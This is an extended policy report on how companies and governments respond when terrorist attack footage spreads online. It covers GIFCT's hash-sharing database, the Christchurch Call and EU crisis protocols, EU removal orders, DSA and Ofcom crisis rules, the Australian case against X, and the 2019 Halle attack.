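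The same problem has worse consequences when the material is evidence of a crime. A witness, a lawyer or a human rights group may upload a terrorist group's video to document a killing. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of an expert discussion, warned that removed material may be impossible to recover even when it has value as evidence. If the uploader kept no other copy, winning an appeal months later may not restore it. The summary gives no figure for such losses, so their scale is unknown.

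Human review should catch many of these cases, but GIFCT's description of the process doesn't guarantee it, and the Global Network Initiative found that such systems are often highly automated. In an emergency, a company may accept more errors, as YouTube did when it removed flagged Christchurch videos without waiting for moderators. Smaller companies have fewer people to check matches. Participants in the discussion also thought wrongful enforcement was more likely to affect groups that already face discrimination or surveillance, including Muslims and speakers of minority languages.

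Another error is adding a hash that shouldn't be in the database. Any other member that checks the hash may then flag the same legitimate file. Feedback is the main way for members to warn one another, yet only about 2 percent of hashes had any at the end of 2025. VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* notes that the figure was about the same a year earlier, although a 2024 working group had looked at improving the database's accuracy.

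Most of the feedback agreed with the labels. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the remaining 98 percent because members choose which hashes to comment on, so the sample isn't random. Old entries are also difficult to recheck because privacy laws require companies to delete the original content after a certain period. Some companies then remove the hash because they can no longer verify it. GIFCT says members "may choose" to do this, so other hashes could remain after the submitting company has deleted the content.

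None of this led the participants to reject hash sharing. One argued that not using it would probably create larger human rights risks, especially for children and potential victims of violence. That seems plausible for attack footage, provided companies review their matches and restore what they wrongly remove. They should also record successful appeals in the shared database, because if company B restores a video without leaving feedback, company C may wrongly remove it too.

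### Adding links and sound

In 2026 GIFCT began working on signals that image and video hashes don't capture. On 18 February it announced a Signals Community of Practice, a group mainly for its members' technical teams. *GIFCT’s 2025 Working Groups Deliver Multistakeholder Outputs Progressing Safety Efforts Online* (Charley G., 2026) lists the group's three subjects as audio analysis, protocols for sharing web addresses, and "user journey mapping". GIFCT didn't define the last term, which seems to mean tracing how users move between services.

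When a person stores a video on one service and advertises it on another, the second service has only a link, with no video to hash. Facebook believed that a link on 8chan started much of the wider circulation of the Christchurch video. The 2022 rules already allowed GIFCT to add hashed links to the database. Hashing a link conceals any personal information in the address, but the hash presumably matches only that exact address, so the same file at a new address would need another entry.

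*GIFCT Partners with UK Home Office on File Sharing Report* (Mellea and Charley G., 2026) found that terrorist material remained available on file-sharing services despite hash matching. Islamist extremists often posted the same content on several services, so removing one copy left the others online. Far-right extremists used such services much less, but their activity had historically peaked just after attacks, when they shared the attackers' content. Companies found it exceptionally difficult to monitor links to these files from other sites. The report recommended sharing web addresses, file names and signs of suspicious behaviour as well as hashes, and investing in tools that let investigators open shortened links safely.

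GIFCT has also drafted a confidentiality agreement for sharing unhashed signals. In August 2026, GIFCT's *Bridging Sectors* (2026) still described the signals group as exploring what members needed, so the work on links and audio had not yet led to an announced addition to the database. Companies need to take more care with privacy as they share more kinds of signals, because a username or a record of someone's movements between services can identify a person who has only watched an attacker's video, whereas a hash identifies the video itself.

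## How do governments join the response?

Hashes and GIFCT alerts pass mainly between companies. Governments take part through their own protocols, which connect officials with the companies' emergency staff. The Christchurch Call's crisis response protocol is open to countries in every region. The EU Crisis Protocol covers the European Union, and the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand have national protocols. All of them are voluntary, so a government must use its ordinary laws to force a company to remove a video.

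### The Call's crisis response protocol

Ardern said in New York in September 2019 that she didn't want any other country to be "left scrambling to respond", as New Zealand had been after the Christchurch attack. New Zealand's foreign ministry quotes her speech in its news item *Significant progress under Christchurch Call announced at UN Leaders' Week*. Brad Smith of Microsoft later compared the arrangements that came out of the Call to doctors on call for an emergency room, according to GZERO Media's *Hearing the Christchurch Call*.

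Governments can start the Call's protocol. For most governments outside the EU, it was the only way to begin a collective response, according to the 2022 comparison of protocols in Saltman's collection. The material must depict or call for imminent serious harm to life and be linked to a suspected terrorist or violent extremist attack.

The situation also has to amount to a crisis. To judge this, the Call uses a risk matrix from the EU's protocol. Decision-makers typically estimate how fast and how widely the content is spreading or is likely to spread, and how many countries and companies it could affect. They use these estimates to judge whether police, regulators and moderators can cope through their usual channels. A video that stayed on one website probably wouldn't qualify, however violent it was, because the government could contact that company directly.

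Public descriptions of the Call's protocol don't specify which officials make the decision, which matrix scores count as a crisis, what the messages contain, or what test is used to end the response. The contact details are confidential because anyone who had them could send false alarms, but the reason for keeping the test secret is less clear.

A general sequence is public, though. In another report in Saltman's collection, Badiei combined the common practices of several protocols with her working group's own ideas:

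1. Someone detects an incident through monitoring, a tip or news reports, and checks that it is real.
2. Officials or companies assess it against their criteria, including whether the content could go viral.
3. If it meets them, they activate the protocol and tell members whether to monitor the situation or do more.
4. Members search for the content, share hashes and the places where it has appeared, preserve data, and report what they have done.
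5. When the incident no longer meets the threshold, they stand down the response, inform those involved, and organise a review.

The Call's protocol may differ in its details, but this is the best public guide to what its participants are likely to do.

### How officials and companies find one another

After the Christchurch attack, Ardern's office struggled to reach the companies. GIFCT's working group on crisis response, which Microsoft facilitated and five EU representatives co-led, built the Incident Response Directory to prevent a repeat. According to GIFCT's *Crisis Response Working Group Annual Output* (2021), each participating country and GIFCT member company provides a primary contact for emergency notifications. These contacts include shared mailboxes, so a message reaches several people instead of one who may be asleep or on holiday. Countries and companies can also list others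 for general contact.

GIFCT keeps the directory. Under the 2021 plan, GIFCT would notify every primary contact the next time anyone started the CIP or another crisis protocol, and each contact would pass the information on within their own country or company. GIFCT's current description of a PCI mentions only "relevant governments" and does not explain how GIFCT decides which ones are relevant.

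Suppose a gunman films an attack in a country outside the EU, and copies reach six services. If a company notices first, GIFCT's Board can start an alert, and GIFCT then informs the government. If officials notice first, they can contact the companies through the Call's protocol while GIFCT checks the case against its own criteria. The government and GIFCT can reach different decisions. For example, a government might see a crisis in bystander footage, which GIFCT's rules exclude from hash sharing.

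MFAT describes the Call, EU and GIFCT protocols as "an interlinking communications network", which seems accurate. They share contacts and information, but nobody is in charge of all three.

Police need different information than moderators do. The working group listed the minimum they require, including information about the attacker and any accomplices, the altered versions of the footage appearing, the companies affected, and the data those companies could provide. It also drafted principles under which companies would disclose critical information about threats to life and preserve data without waiting for a request. Preservation matters because a company that deletes an attacker's account may also delete evidence about who helped him.

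Such exchanges can involve personal data. By July 2021, the working group hadn't settled how to handle them, and its leaders were looking for another forum to deal with police requirements. The group had only 19 members and limited involvement from civil society, so the people most likely to object on privacy grounds had little part in the drafting.

The same group decided when governments and companies should review a response together. A joint debrief is mandatory if at least two protocols have started. The affected government leads it with GIFCT, ideally within six weeks of the attack, and civil society takes part. If only one protocol has started, a debrief happens only if someone requests it.

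### The Wellington workshop and later exercises

The Call's protocol had its first big test at a two-day workshop in Wellington in December 2019, ten weeks after the protocol was announced. YouTube funded and hosted the workshop. About 120 people from governments, companies and civil society attended, according to *YouTube’s Ongoing Commitment to the Christchurch Call* (Young, 2019). The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, helped write the fictional scenarios and guide the discussions. In her announcement, Ardern described the scenarios as deliberately confronting and said they took evolving risks into account.

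The organisers wanted to build relationships between the sectors, test the Call's protocol alongside the others, and collect feedback for GIFCT's working group on crisis response. Young, who worked on public policy for Google in New Zealand, reported that the workshop achieved all three aims. He didn't mention how long participants took to reach one another, or any step that failed. His account is good evidence that the right people met and practised, but it can't show whether the protocol was ready for a real attack.

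The Call updated its protocol in 2021. The workshop may have contributed, since one of its purposes was to produce recommendations, but the public accounts don't link any particular change to it.

In November 2021, Europol hosted an exercise for the owners of all the known protocols. The 2022 comparison cites the exercise when calling for more work on sharing information about threats to life and on preserving data for police. The working group's report had already raised both problems in July 2021, so the exercise seems to have confirmed them without solving them.

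Europol and the European Commission have also held an exercise that covered what happens when several protocols start at once and how governments and companies communicate in real time, according to Counter Terror Business' *Tabletop exercise to disrupt terrorist content online*. A company could receive slightly different requests about the same video from national police, Europol and GIFCT. More contacts wouldn't help if its staff spent the first hour answering duplicate requests.

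GIFCT (2022) built its own exercises on those led by Europol and the Call, adding human rights and public communication. Participants had difficulty telling an attacker's footage from a bystander's, which is still the most specific published finding from any of these exercises. This problem affects governments more than GIFCT, because several government protocols allow officials to consider bystander footage case by case.

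### The EU Crisis Protocol

Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, announced the EU's protocol at the Paris meeting that launched the Christchurch Call. Europol held a first exercise on 11 September 2019, according to the Regional Cooperation Council's *Fighting Terrorism Online* (2019). The EU Internet Forum endorsed the protocol on 7 October. The Commission had set up the forum in 2015 to bring together technology companies, national governments and Europol, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *EU Internet Forum adopts “Crisis Protocol” to prevent viral spread*.

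Facebook, Twitter, Google, Microsoft, Dropbox, JustPaste.it and Snap were among the companies that agreed to work within the protocol, according to EU Reporter's *Fighting #Terrorism online* (2019). Snap didn't join GIFCT until 2025, so for about five years the EU's protocol gave European governments an emergency link to a large service that GIFCT's member alerts didn't reach.

Europol played a central part in the protocol from the start. In *Opening remarks by Commissioner Avramopoulos at the 5th Ministerial Meeting* (2019), Dimitris Avramopoulos, the commissioner for home affairs, credited Europol's expertise and experience when he asked ministers to endorse the protocol. The European Commission set out the current procedure when it revised the protocol in May 2023.

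The response begins when someone identifies a possible crisis and assesses its geographical scope and potential to go viral. If a company notices the crisis first, it alerts the affected member states, Europol, or both. If Europol or a member state notices first, it alerts the companies through existing channels. They also inform any affected country outside the EU.

Europol then sets up a Crisis Coordination Team to support the member states, the companies and other partners. National police prepare operational plans. Officials refer content to the companies in real time, share web addresses and hashtags, and keep a log of the crisis. The companies and police also voluntarily tell one another what they have done to remove the material or block access to it. A referral is a request to review content, and the company decides what to do under its own rules unless a binding order applies.

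During the response, the protocol calls for proportionate, targeted moderation and for preserving content so that courts can review it and users can seek redress. This could protect some of the evidence that hash matching would otherwise remove, although the Commission's summary doesn't specify how long companies should keep the content. Afterwards, everyone directly involved assesses the response and looks for gaps, and they can also hold a wider debrief with other groups.

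The EU's protocol has a practical advantage over the Call's. Europol is a permanent police agency with staff who can run a coordination team, and it serves a fixed group of countries with many laws in common. The Call has no comparable agency and has to connect countries with very different laws and police forces.

### National protocols

The United Kingdom's protocol is the oldest. The government developed it in 2017 after several terrorist attacks with an online element, including the Manchester Arena bombing that May. It can cover bystander footage if the footage meets a certain threshold and breaks the companies' terms of service. The 2022 comparison gives few other details.

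New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs leads the country's national process. The department's *How NZ responds to online crises* describes a crisis as involving significantly harmful content that has spread across several countries or services and is likely to cause significant harm to New Zealanders who see it. Officials rate how harmful and how viral the content is, and the two ratings together determine which of three levels applies.

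At the lowest level, agencies follow their normal procedures, and at the middle level they also keep monitoring. Only the top level starts a coordinated crisis response. The department gives the Christchurch attack as an example of the top level and the 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, as an example of the middle one. An attack can therefore be a national emergency where it happens without starting a coordinated crisis response in New Zealand.

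The following table compares the national process in New Zealand with the two international protocols for governments.

| | Call crisis response protocol | EU Crisis Protocol | New Zealand's process |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Violent content linked to a suspected terrorist or violent extremist attack, if the risk matrix indicates a crisis | Terrorist or violent extremist content linked to a real-world attack and spreading virally, judged with the same matrix | Significantly harmful content with a broad spread that is likely to harm New Zealanders |
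| **Coordinator** | Not public | Europol, through a Crisis Coordination Team | Department of Internal Affairs |
| **Membership** | Participating governments and companies; the list of contacts is confidential | EU member states, Europol and participating companies | Government agencies, companies and civil society |
| **Closing rule** | Not public | No threshold in the Commission's summary; a joint assessment follows | None in the department's summary |

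Judging by what is public, the closing rules are the weakest part of all three protocols. GIFCT is more open about them, since it at least names its grounds for closing an alert.

### What the 2022 comparison found

New Zealand led the comparison for GIFCT's working group, in coordination with the Christchurch Call. The group first asked governments whether they had any protocols it didn't know about, and found none. It then sent a detailed questionnaire to the six known protocol owners: the European Commission, GIFCT, the Call, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The owners were largely describing their own work, so the comparison is more reliable on how the protocols are meant to operate than on how well they work.

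The protocols overlapped heavily, partly because their designers knew of one another's work. All of them focused on extreme violence, and most had similar criteria for what counts as a crisis. The group considered this useful because similar rules make it easier for protocols to work together. Some material was covered only by Australia's protocol, including extremely violent conduct, or only by New Zealand's, including other seriously harmful content.

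By mid-2022, GIFCT had activated the CIP only three times, and participants had rarely used any of the protocols to start a coordinated removal of content. The group thought rare use was appropriate because people make mistakes when they decide quickly. It also thought the protocols had strengthened relationships, improved monitoring and made participants more aware of what was happening online. These gains are more modest than stopping a video from spreading, but they address the problem Ardern's office had in March 2019.

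The most serious gap was that too few governments took part. The group wanted GIFCT and the Christchurch Call to extend the directory and the Call's protocol to more governments, with safeguards for countries where human rights protections are weaker. An alert can give police information about users, so expanding the network could also make it more dangerous for them. The Call has since gained supporters, but the number of governments in its crisis protocol isn't public.

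Smaller online services were another gap. The group recommended surveying them to find out what stopped them from responding well, and recruiting suitable companies to GIFCT, whose membership has since grown. It also suggested discussing legislation and enforcement for companies that refused to cooperate.

Several recommendations have led to visible changes. GIFCT held the formal debrief on Buffalo that the group had asked for. In 2023, the EU added crisis communication principles to its protocol that advise governments to give the public factual information, counter false claims and avoid helping the attackers. The group had also warned that GIFCT's definitions didn't suit attacks by individuals with mixed ideologies and no organisation. GIFCT's 2025 alert types partly address this because they depend more on what an attacker did online than on whether the attacker belonged to an organisation.

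Progress on the technical recommendations has been slower. In 2026, GIFCT was still working on the audio hashing and hashed links the group had recommended. The group also proposed work on better measures of success, but GIFCT still does not publish the total number of matches.

The comparison also recommended a larger role for civil society, for instance in helping companies and governments find violent content. InternetNZ's *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call* reports that civil society representatives made a similar request at a Call summit, arguing that affected communities and local experts could help identify the right response. The Call already had a civil society advisory network, but its members evidently weren't guaranteed a role in emergencies.

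### From a government unit to a foundation

New Zealand's government ran much of the Christchurch Call for its first five years. The prime minister's department and the foreign ministry jointly ran the Christchurch Call Unit. The department supplied staff and brought the participants together, while the ministry hosted the website and used its embassies to reach other countries. Paul Ash led the unit in 2023, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *The Prime Minister’s Special Envoy for the Christchurch Call* (2023).

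After Ardern resigned as prime minister, her successor, Chris Hipkins, appointed her special envoy for the Call from April 2023. She was unpaid, but the cabinet approved up to NZ$625,000 over two financial years for her staff, travel and events. Ardern could represent the Call's leaders, Hipkins and Macron, but they remained responsible for decisions about it.

In May 2024, French President Emmanuel Macron and New Zealand Prime Minister Christopher Luxon launched the Christchurch Call Foundation, an independent charity based in Wellington. New Zealand's public funding for the Call was to end on 30 June. Members of the Call and philanthropic donors had already pledged money, according to Scoop's *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*. Former Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern remained involved in the Call's work.

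In *The Christchurch Call Foundation* (2024), the philanthropic foundation Carnegie Corporation of New York reports making a 12-month grant that December to support the launch. GiveRadar, a website that compiles charity filings, lists the new body's annual revenue as about NZ$4 million on its page *The Christchurch Call Foundation*. That figure covers all the Foundation's work, including research on algorithms and preventing radicalisation, so it doesn't show how much the Foundation spends on crisis response.

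The change removed the Call's dependence on one country's budget, but it may also have made it harder for the Call to reach governments during an attack. A charity has less authority than a prime minister's office, which can telephone another government and expect an answer. France and New Zealand could still telephone other governments themselves. Badiei argued that the Call's wider community, including civil society, should govern the Foundation.

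At the launch, 56 governments and 19 online service providers supported the Call, more than twice as many of each as in May 2019. The Call also worked with 13 partner organisations and more than 50 civil society groups. But supporting the Call is a political commitment and doesn't by itself add a government's emergency contact to the directory.

The United States stayed out of the Christchurch Call in 2019 but joined in 2021 under President Biden. In September 2022, Ardern launched a project on the effects of recommendation algorithms, with the United States as New Zealand's partner. The State Department and the FBI also took part in GIFCT's working groups in 2021 and 2022. These links date from a previous administration, so they are weak evidence of how far the US government would rely on the Call in an emergency now.

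### Use of the Call's protocol in 2025 and 2026

Ardern said in 2024 that the Call had helped to establish a response model that had been activated more than 300 times in over 40 countries, according to Pearse's *NZ and France create Christchurch Call Foundation*. That figure can't refer to the CIP, which GIFCT had activated only three times by mid-2022. It probably includes the many times when GIFCT's staff and members shared news of an attack without starting a formal alert.

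No public record confirms that any government started the Call's protocol in 2025 or 2026. GIFCT's notices don't show whether one did, because GIFCT informs governments as part of its own procedure. For example, GIFCT told the Italian government about the Rome alert in September 2026, but that doesn't mean Italy or anyone else had activated the Call's protocol. Italy could also have turned to Europol.

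Governments may have used the Call's contacts without announcing it, or GIFCT's alerts and direct calls to companies may have been enough. AEI's sceptical review, *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, concluded that the platforms had made most of the real gains in monitoring content. Its example was a tool for smaller services that the Call promoted but Google had developed. That example concerns everyday moderation, so it doesn't show that the crisis protocol is unnecessary. The Foundation could make the protocol's value easier to judge by publishing the date of each activation and the number of governments and companies that responded, without revealing contact details.

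## What does the law now require in a crisis?

An authority in any EU country can now order an online service to take down terrorist content within an hour, and a service that repeatedly fails to comply can face a large fine. No such power covered the whole EU when the Christchurch video spread in 2019. Britain's regulator has decided that riskier services should have crisis plans, and Australia has tried to make a company remove footage worldwide. These laws can apply to companies that ignore voluntary alerts, but they do much less about the many copies that spread in the first hours, which companies still handle mostly on their own initiative.

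### The one-hour removal order

The EU's power comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784 on addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online* (2021). It applies to services that store material for users and make it available to the public, such as social networks, video sites and file-sharing services, but not to email or private messaging. A company based outside the EU must comply if it has many users in an EU country or aims its service at one, and it must appoint a legal representative in the EU.

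To issue an order, officials record the exact web address of the material and explain in writing why it counts as terrorist content. They sign the order electronically and send it to the company's contact point. The company has one hour from receipt to remove the material or block access to it throughout the EU. It must report the time of removal and preserve what it removed for six months, in case a court or an investigator needs it.

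The authority must normally explain the procedure to a company 12 hours before sending its first order. It can skip this step in an emergency, such as when someone's life is in imminent danger or the material shows ongoing violence. A company that can't comply for technical reasons beyond its control must tell the authority, and its one-hour deadline starts running once the obstacle is gone. The maximum fine for systematic or persistent failure to meet the deadline must be 4 percent of the company's global turnover.

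An attacker's video can qualify as terrorist content if it glorifies an attack in a way that creates a danger of further attacks. Videos shared for journalism, research, education or art don't qualify. Officials therefore have to consider why someone posted a clip and whether the attack was terrorism, which can be hard in the first hours. GIFCT could alert its members to the Memphis shootings of 2022 without knowing the gunman's motive, but an authority would have had more trouble justifying an order.

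The one-hour deadline also starts only when the company receives an order. Suppose the EU's rules had applied in Christchurch, where the stream ended at 1.51 pm. If an official had found the video at 2.15 pm and sent an order at 2.30 pm, Facebook would have had until 3.30 pm to act. In fact, it removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police. An order identifies material by its web address, so officials would also have had to find every other copy and list its address.

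### Orders to a company in another country

Many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a French authority, for example, often needs to send an order there. It sends the order directly to the company and a copy to the Irish authority. The company must act within an hour, without waiting for Irish approval.

The Irish authority may then check, within 72 hours, whether the order seriously or manifestly breaks the regulation or violates fundamental rights. The company can request a check within 48 hours of receiving the order, and the user who posted the material can do so within 48 hours of receiving the reasons for its removal. The authority must answer such a request within 72 hours. If it finds a breach, the order loses its force and the company must restore the material at once, unless the company's own rules forbid the material.

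A news report that a company takes down on Monday morning could therefore stay offline until Saturday morning, even if everyone meets the deadlines. By then most of the public's need for it may have passed. In January 2026, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) proposed that someone outside the issuing authority should oversee removal orders. It also wanted stronger protection for media independence and regular workshops to help authorities interpret the rules consistently.

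### The duty to report a threat to life

A company that becomes aware of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life must promptly inform the police or prosecutors in the country concerned. If it can't tell which country that is, it must inform the contact point in its home country and send the information to Europol. The company doesn't have to search for such threats.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online services, contains a broader duty. *ProtectEU* (2026), the European Commission's counterterrorism agenda, describes it as covering any suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The motive doesn't matter, so the duty would apply even before anyone knows whether an attack is terrorism.

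These duties matter most before or during an attack. The Christchurch attacker announced his plans on 8chan five minutes before his livestream began, and a company that noticed a post like that today would have to report it. But the company would only have to tell the authorities. GIFCT alerts are meant to warn the other services on which an attacker has accounts.

### How often authorities use the regulation

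Use of the regulation started slowly. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2024) counted at least 349 removal orders from six member states by the end of 2023. Authorities issued several hundred orders after the attack on Israel that October, so one event accounted for much of the early use.

The Commission published its full evaluation in November 2026. Member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). The Commission had counted 2,032 as of December 2025, so authorities issued orders about twice as fast in 2026 as before.

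Companies took the content down in 92 percent of cases, according to data up to April 2025. That figure counts removals whether or not they happened within the hour, and a large share of the orders came later. Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026) reports that the Commission concluded the rules had proved effective. The numbers support the claim that most companies obey, but they are weaker evidence that orders limit the spread of a video, since Facebook alone removed about 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch footage in one day.

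Over the same period, member states sent almost 190,000 non-binding referrals, or about 56 for every order. Even authorities that can compel a company mostly begin with a request, perhaps because a referral takes less work. The Irish police issued only one order in 2025, and the content came down, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

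Ecorys, a consultancy that evaluated the Dutch law implementing the regulation, found no evidence in the Netherlands of the excessive removal by companies that critics of the regulation had feared. It also found the law's wider effect hard to measure.

### Crisis powers in the Digital Services Act

The DSA has two provisions for crises. Article 36 is binding, but it covers only the platforms and search engines the Commission has designated as very large, generally those used by at least 10 percent of the EU's population each month. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of search engines in August 2026, so a crisis decision could now apply to an AI company. A small file-sharing site would be exempt, even if it hosted the copy of the terrorist content that everyone else was linking to.

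Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the article, which defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, must first recommend action. The Commission can then require companies to assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat, take proportionate measures against it, and report back. Each company chooses its own measures. The requirement lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

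Article 36 involves so many steps that it is poorly suited to the first hours after an attack. It could be more useful over the following weeks, for example if recommendation algorithms kept promoting calls for revenge. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022) recommended safeguards and raised concerns about how the mechanism would affect fundamental rights.

Article 48 lets the Commission invite companies to draw up voluntary crisis protocols on the Board's recommendation. According to the text Prighter reproduces, the Commission must aim to ensure that each protocol clearly sets out what counts as a crisis, what each participant does, how to activate the protocol and how long the measures last.

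There is no public record of the Commission using Article 36. Work on Article 48 has gone further, though it doesn't appear to have produced a finished protocol. In November 2025 the Commission was preparing a protocol for major incidents of information manipulation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Three months later, the Commission announced that it would turn the voluntary EU Crisis Protocol into an EU Online Crisis Response Framework anchored in the DSA. Europol would build a technical platform for coordinating the response. The Commission also promised guidance on handling bystander footage.

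### Ofcom's crisis measures

Britain's rules grew out of the disorder that followed a fatal attack in Southport in 2024. That October, Ofcom told the government it would propose a crisis measure, according to its *Crisis response protocol criteria and internal assessment methodology*. Ofcom published the proposal in June 2025 and its final decision on 9 June 2026.

Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an exceptional event that puts the safety of the British public at serious risk. It must also be highly likely that the threat resulted from, or will cause, a significant increase in certain illegal or harmful content on a service. That content includes terrorism, hate, threats and foreign interference. An attack abroad can count only if it seriously threatens public safety in the UK.

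The measures apply to services where users share content with one another. Any such service at high risk of the relevant harms should have a written crisis protocol, and so should large ones at medium risk. The protocol has to include:

- the warning signs that the company will monitor, which might be news reports, a jump in complaints or information from other services;
- a crisis team with members senior enough to make decisions quickly;
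- the steps the company will take, such as moving moderators to the crisis or searching for related content.

Large services should also open a dedicated channel for the police once a crisis begins. After the crisis, or after 90 days if that comes sooner, the company reviews its response and records its key decisions. It doesn't have to publish the review, but Ofcom can demand a copy.

Ofcom can't declare a crisis itself, as the European Audiovisual Observatory points out. Each company decides when to activate its protocol, so two services could reach different conclusions about the same attack. A GIFCT alert could plausibly reduce such differences, since Ofcom accepts information from other services as a warning sign, but the measures don't require companies to pass warnings on.

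Some respondents wanted Ofcom to include pandemics, misinformation and generative AI services. Ofcom replied that it had no power to cover misinformation unless the content was illegal or harmful to children under the Online Safety Act. This gap is notable because false claims about the attacker's identity helped fuel the disorder after Southport. An AI service may have to follow the measures if it lets users share content with each other and meets the risk criteria.

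The measures are somewhat less binding than a direct legal order because they belong to Ofcom's codes of practice, and a company can meet its duties under the Act in another way. They also have to go through a parliamentary process before they take effect, and in June Ofcom (2026) gave no date for that.

### Australia's attempt to remove footage worldwide

An EU removal order applies only within the EU. Australia tested whether one country's order could apply beyond its borders. On 15 April 2024, an attacker stabbed a bishop during a service at a church in the Sydney suburb of Wakeley. The church's livestream recorded the attack, and police treated it as terrorism.

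The next day Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to remove the footage. The dispute came to centre on 65 posts, which X blocked for users in Australia but left up elsewhere. Australians could still see them with a virtual private network, which makes a device appear to be in another country. Inman Grant argued that X therefore hadn't removed the footage as the law required, and asked the Federal Court to make the company hide the posts from everyone.

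The court granted a temporary order on 22 April, but on 13 May Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend it. Australian law required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the material. Kennett accepted that X might reasonably choose to remove it globally, but didn't think the law could require that. Otherwise, an Australian official would be deciding what people worldwide could see, and Kennett expected other countries to ignore or disparage such an order. Inman Grant dropped the case in June.

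The case is a weak precedent in some ways, since it concerned a temporary order under one country's statute. But it exposed a general problem, because if Australia could have a video removed worldwide, so could a government that wanted to hide evidence of its own violence. GIFCT's system avoids this problem because each member can apply its own rules in every country where it operates. It wouldn't have helped much in Wakeley, however. The attacker hadn't made the footage, so members couldn't have used an alert to add it to their shared database.

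### Compulsion or voluntary alerts?

The strongest argument for legal requirements is that some companies won't cooperate voluntarily. X left GIFCT in 2025, but it must still respond to removal orders under the EU regulation, and its *TERREG Report 2025* describes what it does to comply. Smaller hosts can be a bigger problem. heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* reports that German police passed on 28 removal orders from other European countries to hosting companies in Germany, 24 of them to a single company. The German regulator had already begun proceedings to fine that company for doing too little about terrorist content, so a voluntary alert would probably have achieved nothing.

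When companies cooperate, an alert has practical advantages over an order. One hash can help many services find thousands of copies without an official having to locate and assess each one. Companies can also act on a warning while the facts are still uncertain, whereas an authority has to justify its order in writing.

Companies may also be more candid when nobody can use what they share against them. Under the EU regulation, two final removal orders within 12 months can lead an authority to classify a company as "exposed" to terrorist content. The company must then take additional measures and report on them every year. In Britain, staff who know that Ofcom may read their review of a crisis have a reason to describe their mistakes carefully. Nobody seems to have measured how much companies hold back for this reason, so the argument rests on incentives. However, a company that fears no consequences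 also has less reason to fix what went wrong.

Overall, the evidence favours keeping voluntary alerts for the first hours and using legal orders against companies that don't respond. The EU is now trying to connect the two approaches. Europol plans a European hash-sharing database that would include content removed under the regulation, so that an order against one copy could help companies find other copies. Checking the database would still be voluntary, because the regulation doesn't let authorities require companies to use automated tools.

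## How did the responses to three attacks unfold?

In Halle, Buffalo and San Diego, someone seems to have copied the attackers' footage before GIFCT started its alert, so the alert could only limit how far the copies spread. GIFCT started its alert about seven hours after the attack began in Halle in 2019, about two hours after the attack in Buffalo in 2022, and the day after the attack in San Diego in 2026. The Buffalo footage reached far more people than the Halle footage did, even though the Buffalo alert came sooner.

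### Halle, October 2019

On 9 October 2019, during Yom Kippur, a gunman failed to get into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and killed two people nearby. He streamed the attack on Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service. In response, GIFCT used the CIP for the first time, 16 days after announcing it.

Twitch said in a statement carried by NDTV that the stream ran for 35 minutes and about five people watched it live. The account's settings then automatically produced a recording, which about 2,200 people viewed before Twitch removed it. Twitch first said the recording was up for 30 minutes, but later corrected this to nearly six hours, the figure given by Wagner (2019) in an account for Tech Against Terrorism, which helps smaller services deal with terrorist material. Reports from the time still use the old figure. VICE News' *The German Synagogue Shooter's Twitch Video Didn't Go Viral. Here's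 Why*, for example, gives a total of 65 minutes on Twitch.

The correction makes Twitch's response look much worse. Thirty minutes could be an ordinary delay in reviewing a report, but six hours suggests nobody at Twitch knew about the recording. The recording didn't appear in Twitch's recommendations or directories, so most viewers probably followed links from other sites.

GIFCT (2019) published its timeline in US Pacific time, nine hours behind Halle. The table shows those times in Halle local time and adds the approximate times of the attack and the stream.

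| Time in Halle | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly before noon | The attacker starts the stream, a few minutes before the attack |
| About 12:30 p.m. | The stream ends, and the automatic recording stays on Twitch |
| About 2 p.m. | GIFCT's founding members exchange their first messages |
| Afternoon, exact time unknown | Copies reach services outside GIFCT |
| About 6:15 p.m. | GIFCT learns of the video and the copies |
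| 7:09 p.m. | GIFCT's board activates the CIP, after Twitch has removed the recording |
| After 7:09 p.m. | GIFCT alerts its members, the German government and Europol |
| 5:17 p.m. the next day | GIFCT closes the alert |

This timeline is unusually informative because it shows both when GIFCT learned of the video and when it activated the protocol, 54 minutes later. Most of the delay came earlier, in the roughly four hours between the members' first messages and the discovery of the video. Eyewitnesses had said that the attacker wore a camera, so the companies had a reason to look for a recording. One was on a service owned by Amazon, which had just joined GIFCT.

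GIFCT told Germany and Europol that an alert was active, but it doesn't say when it told them. It set a later time when it could share some details. Afterwards, it promised to streamline its decisions and communicate more with the others involved.

During the alert, members shared hashes of 36 visually distinct videos. GIFCT compared this with the far larger number of versions that appeared in a similar period after Christchurch, and concluded that the Halle material had much less impact online. GIFCT didn't give the number of individual hashes. According to figures Bromell collected, by July 2020 Halle material made up 2 percent (roughly 6,000) of a database of about 300,000 hashes, compared with 6.8 percent for Christchurch.

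The video spread on services that GIFCT's alert didn't reach. Wagner cites the researcher Megan Squire, who found that about 15,625 accounts on the messaging service Telegram had watched it, not counting private channels. The Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* put the number of views on Telegram at 53,000. One account can view a video several times, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but both are many times the audience on Twitch.

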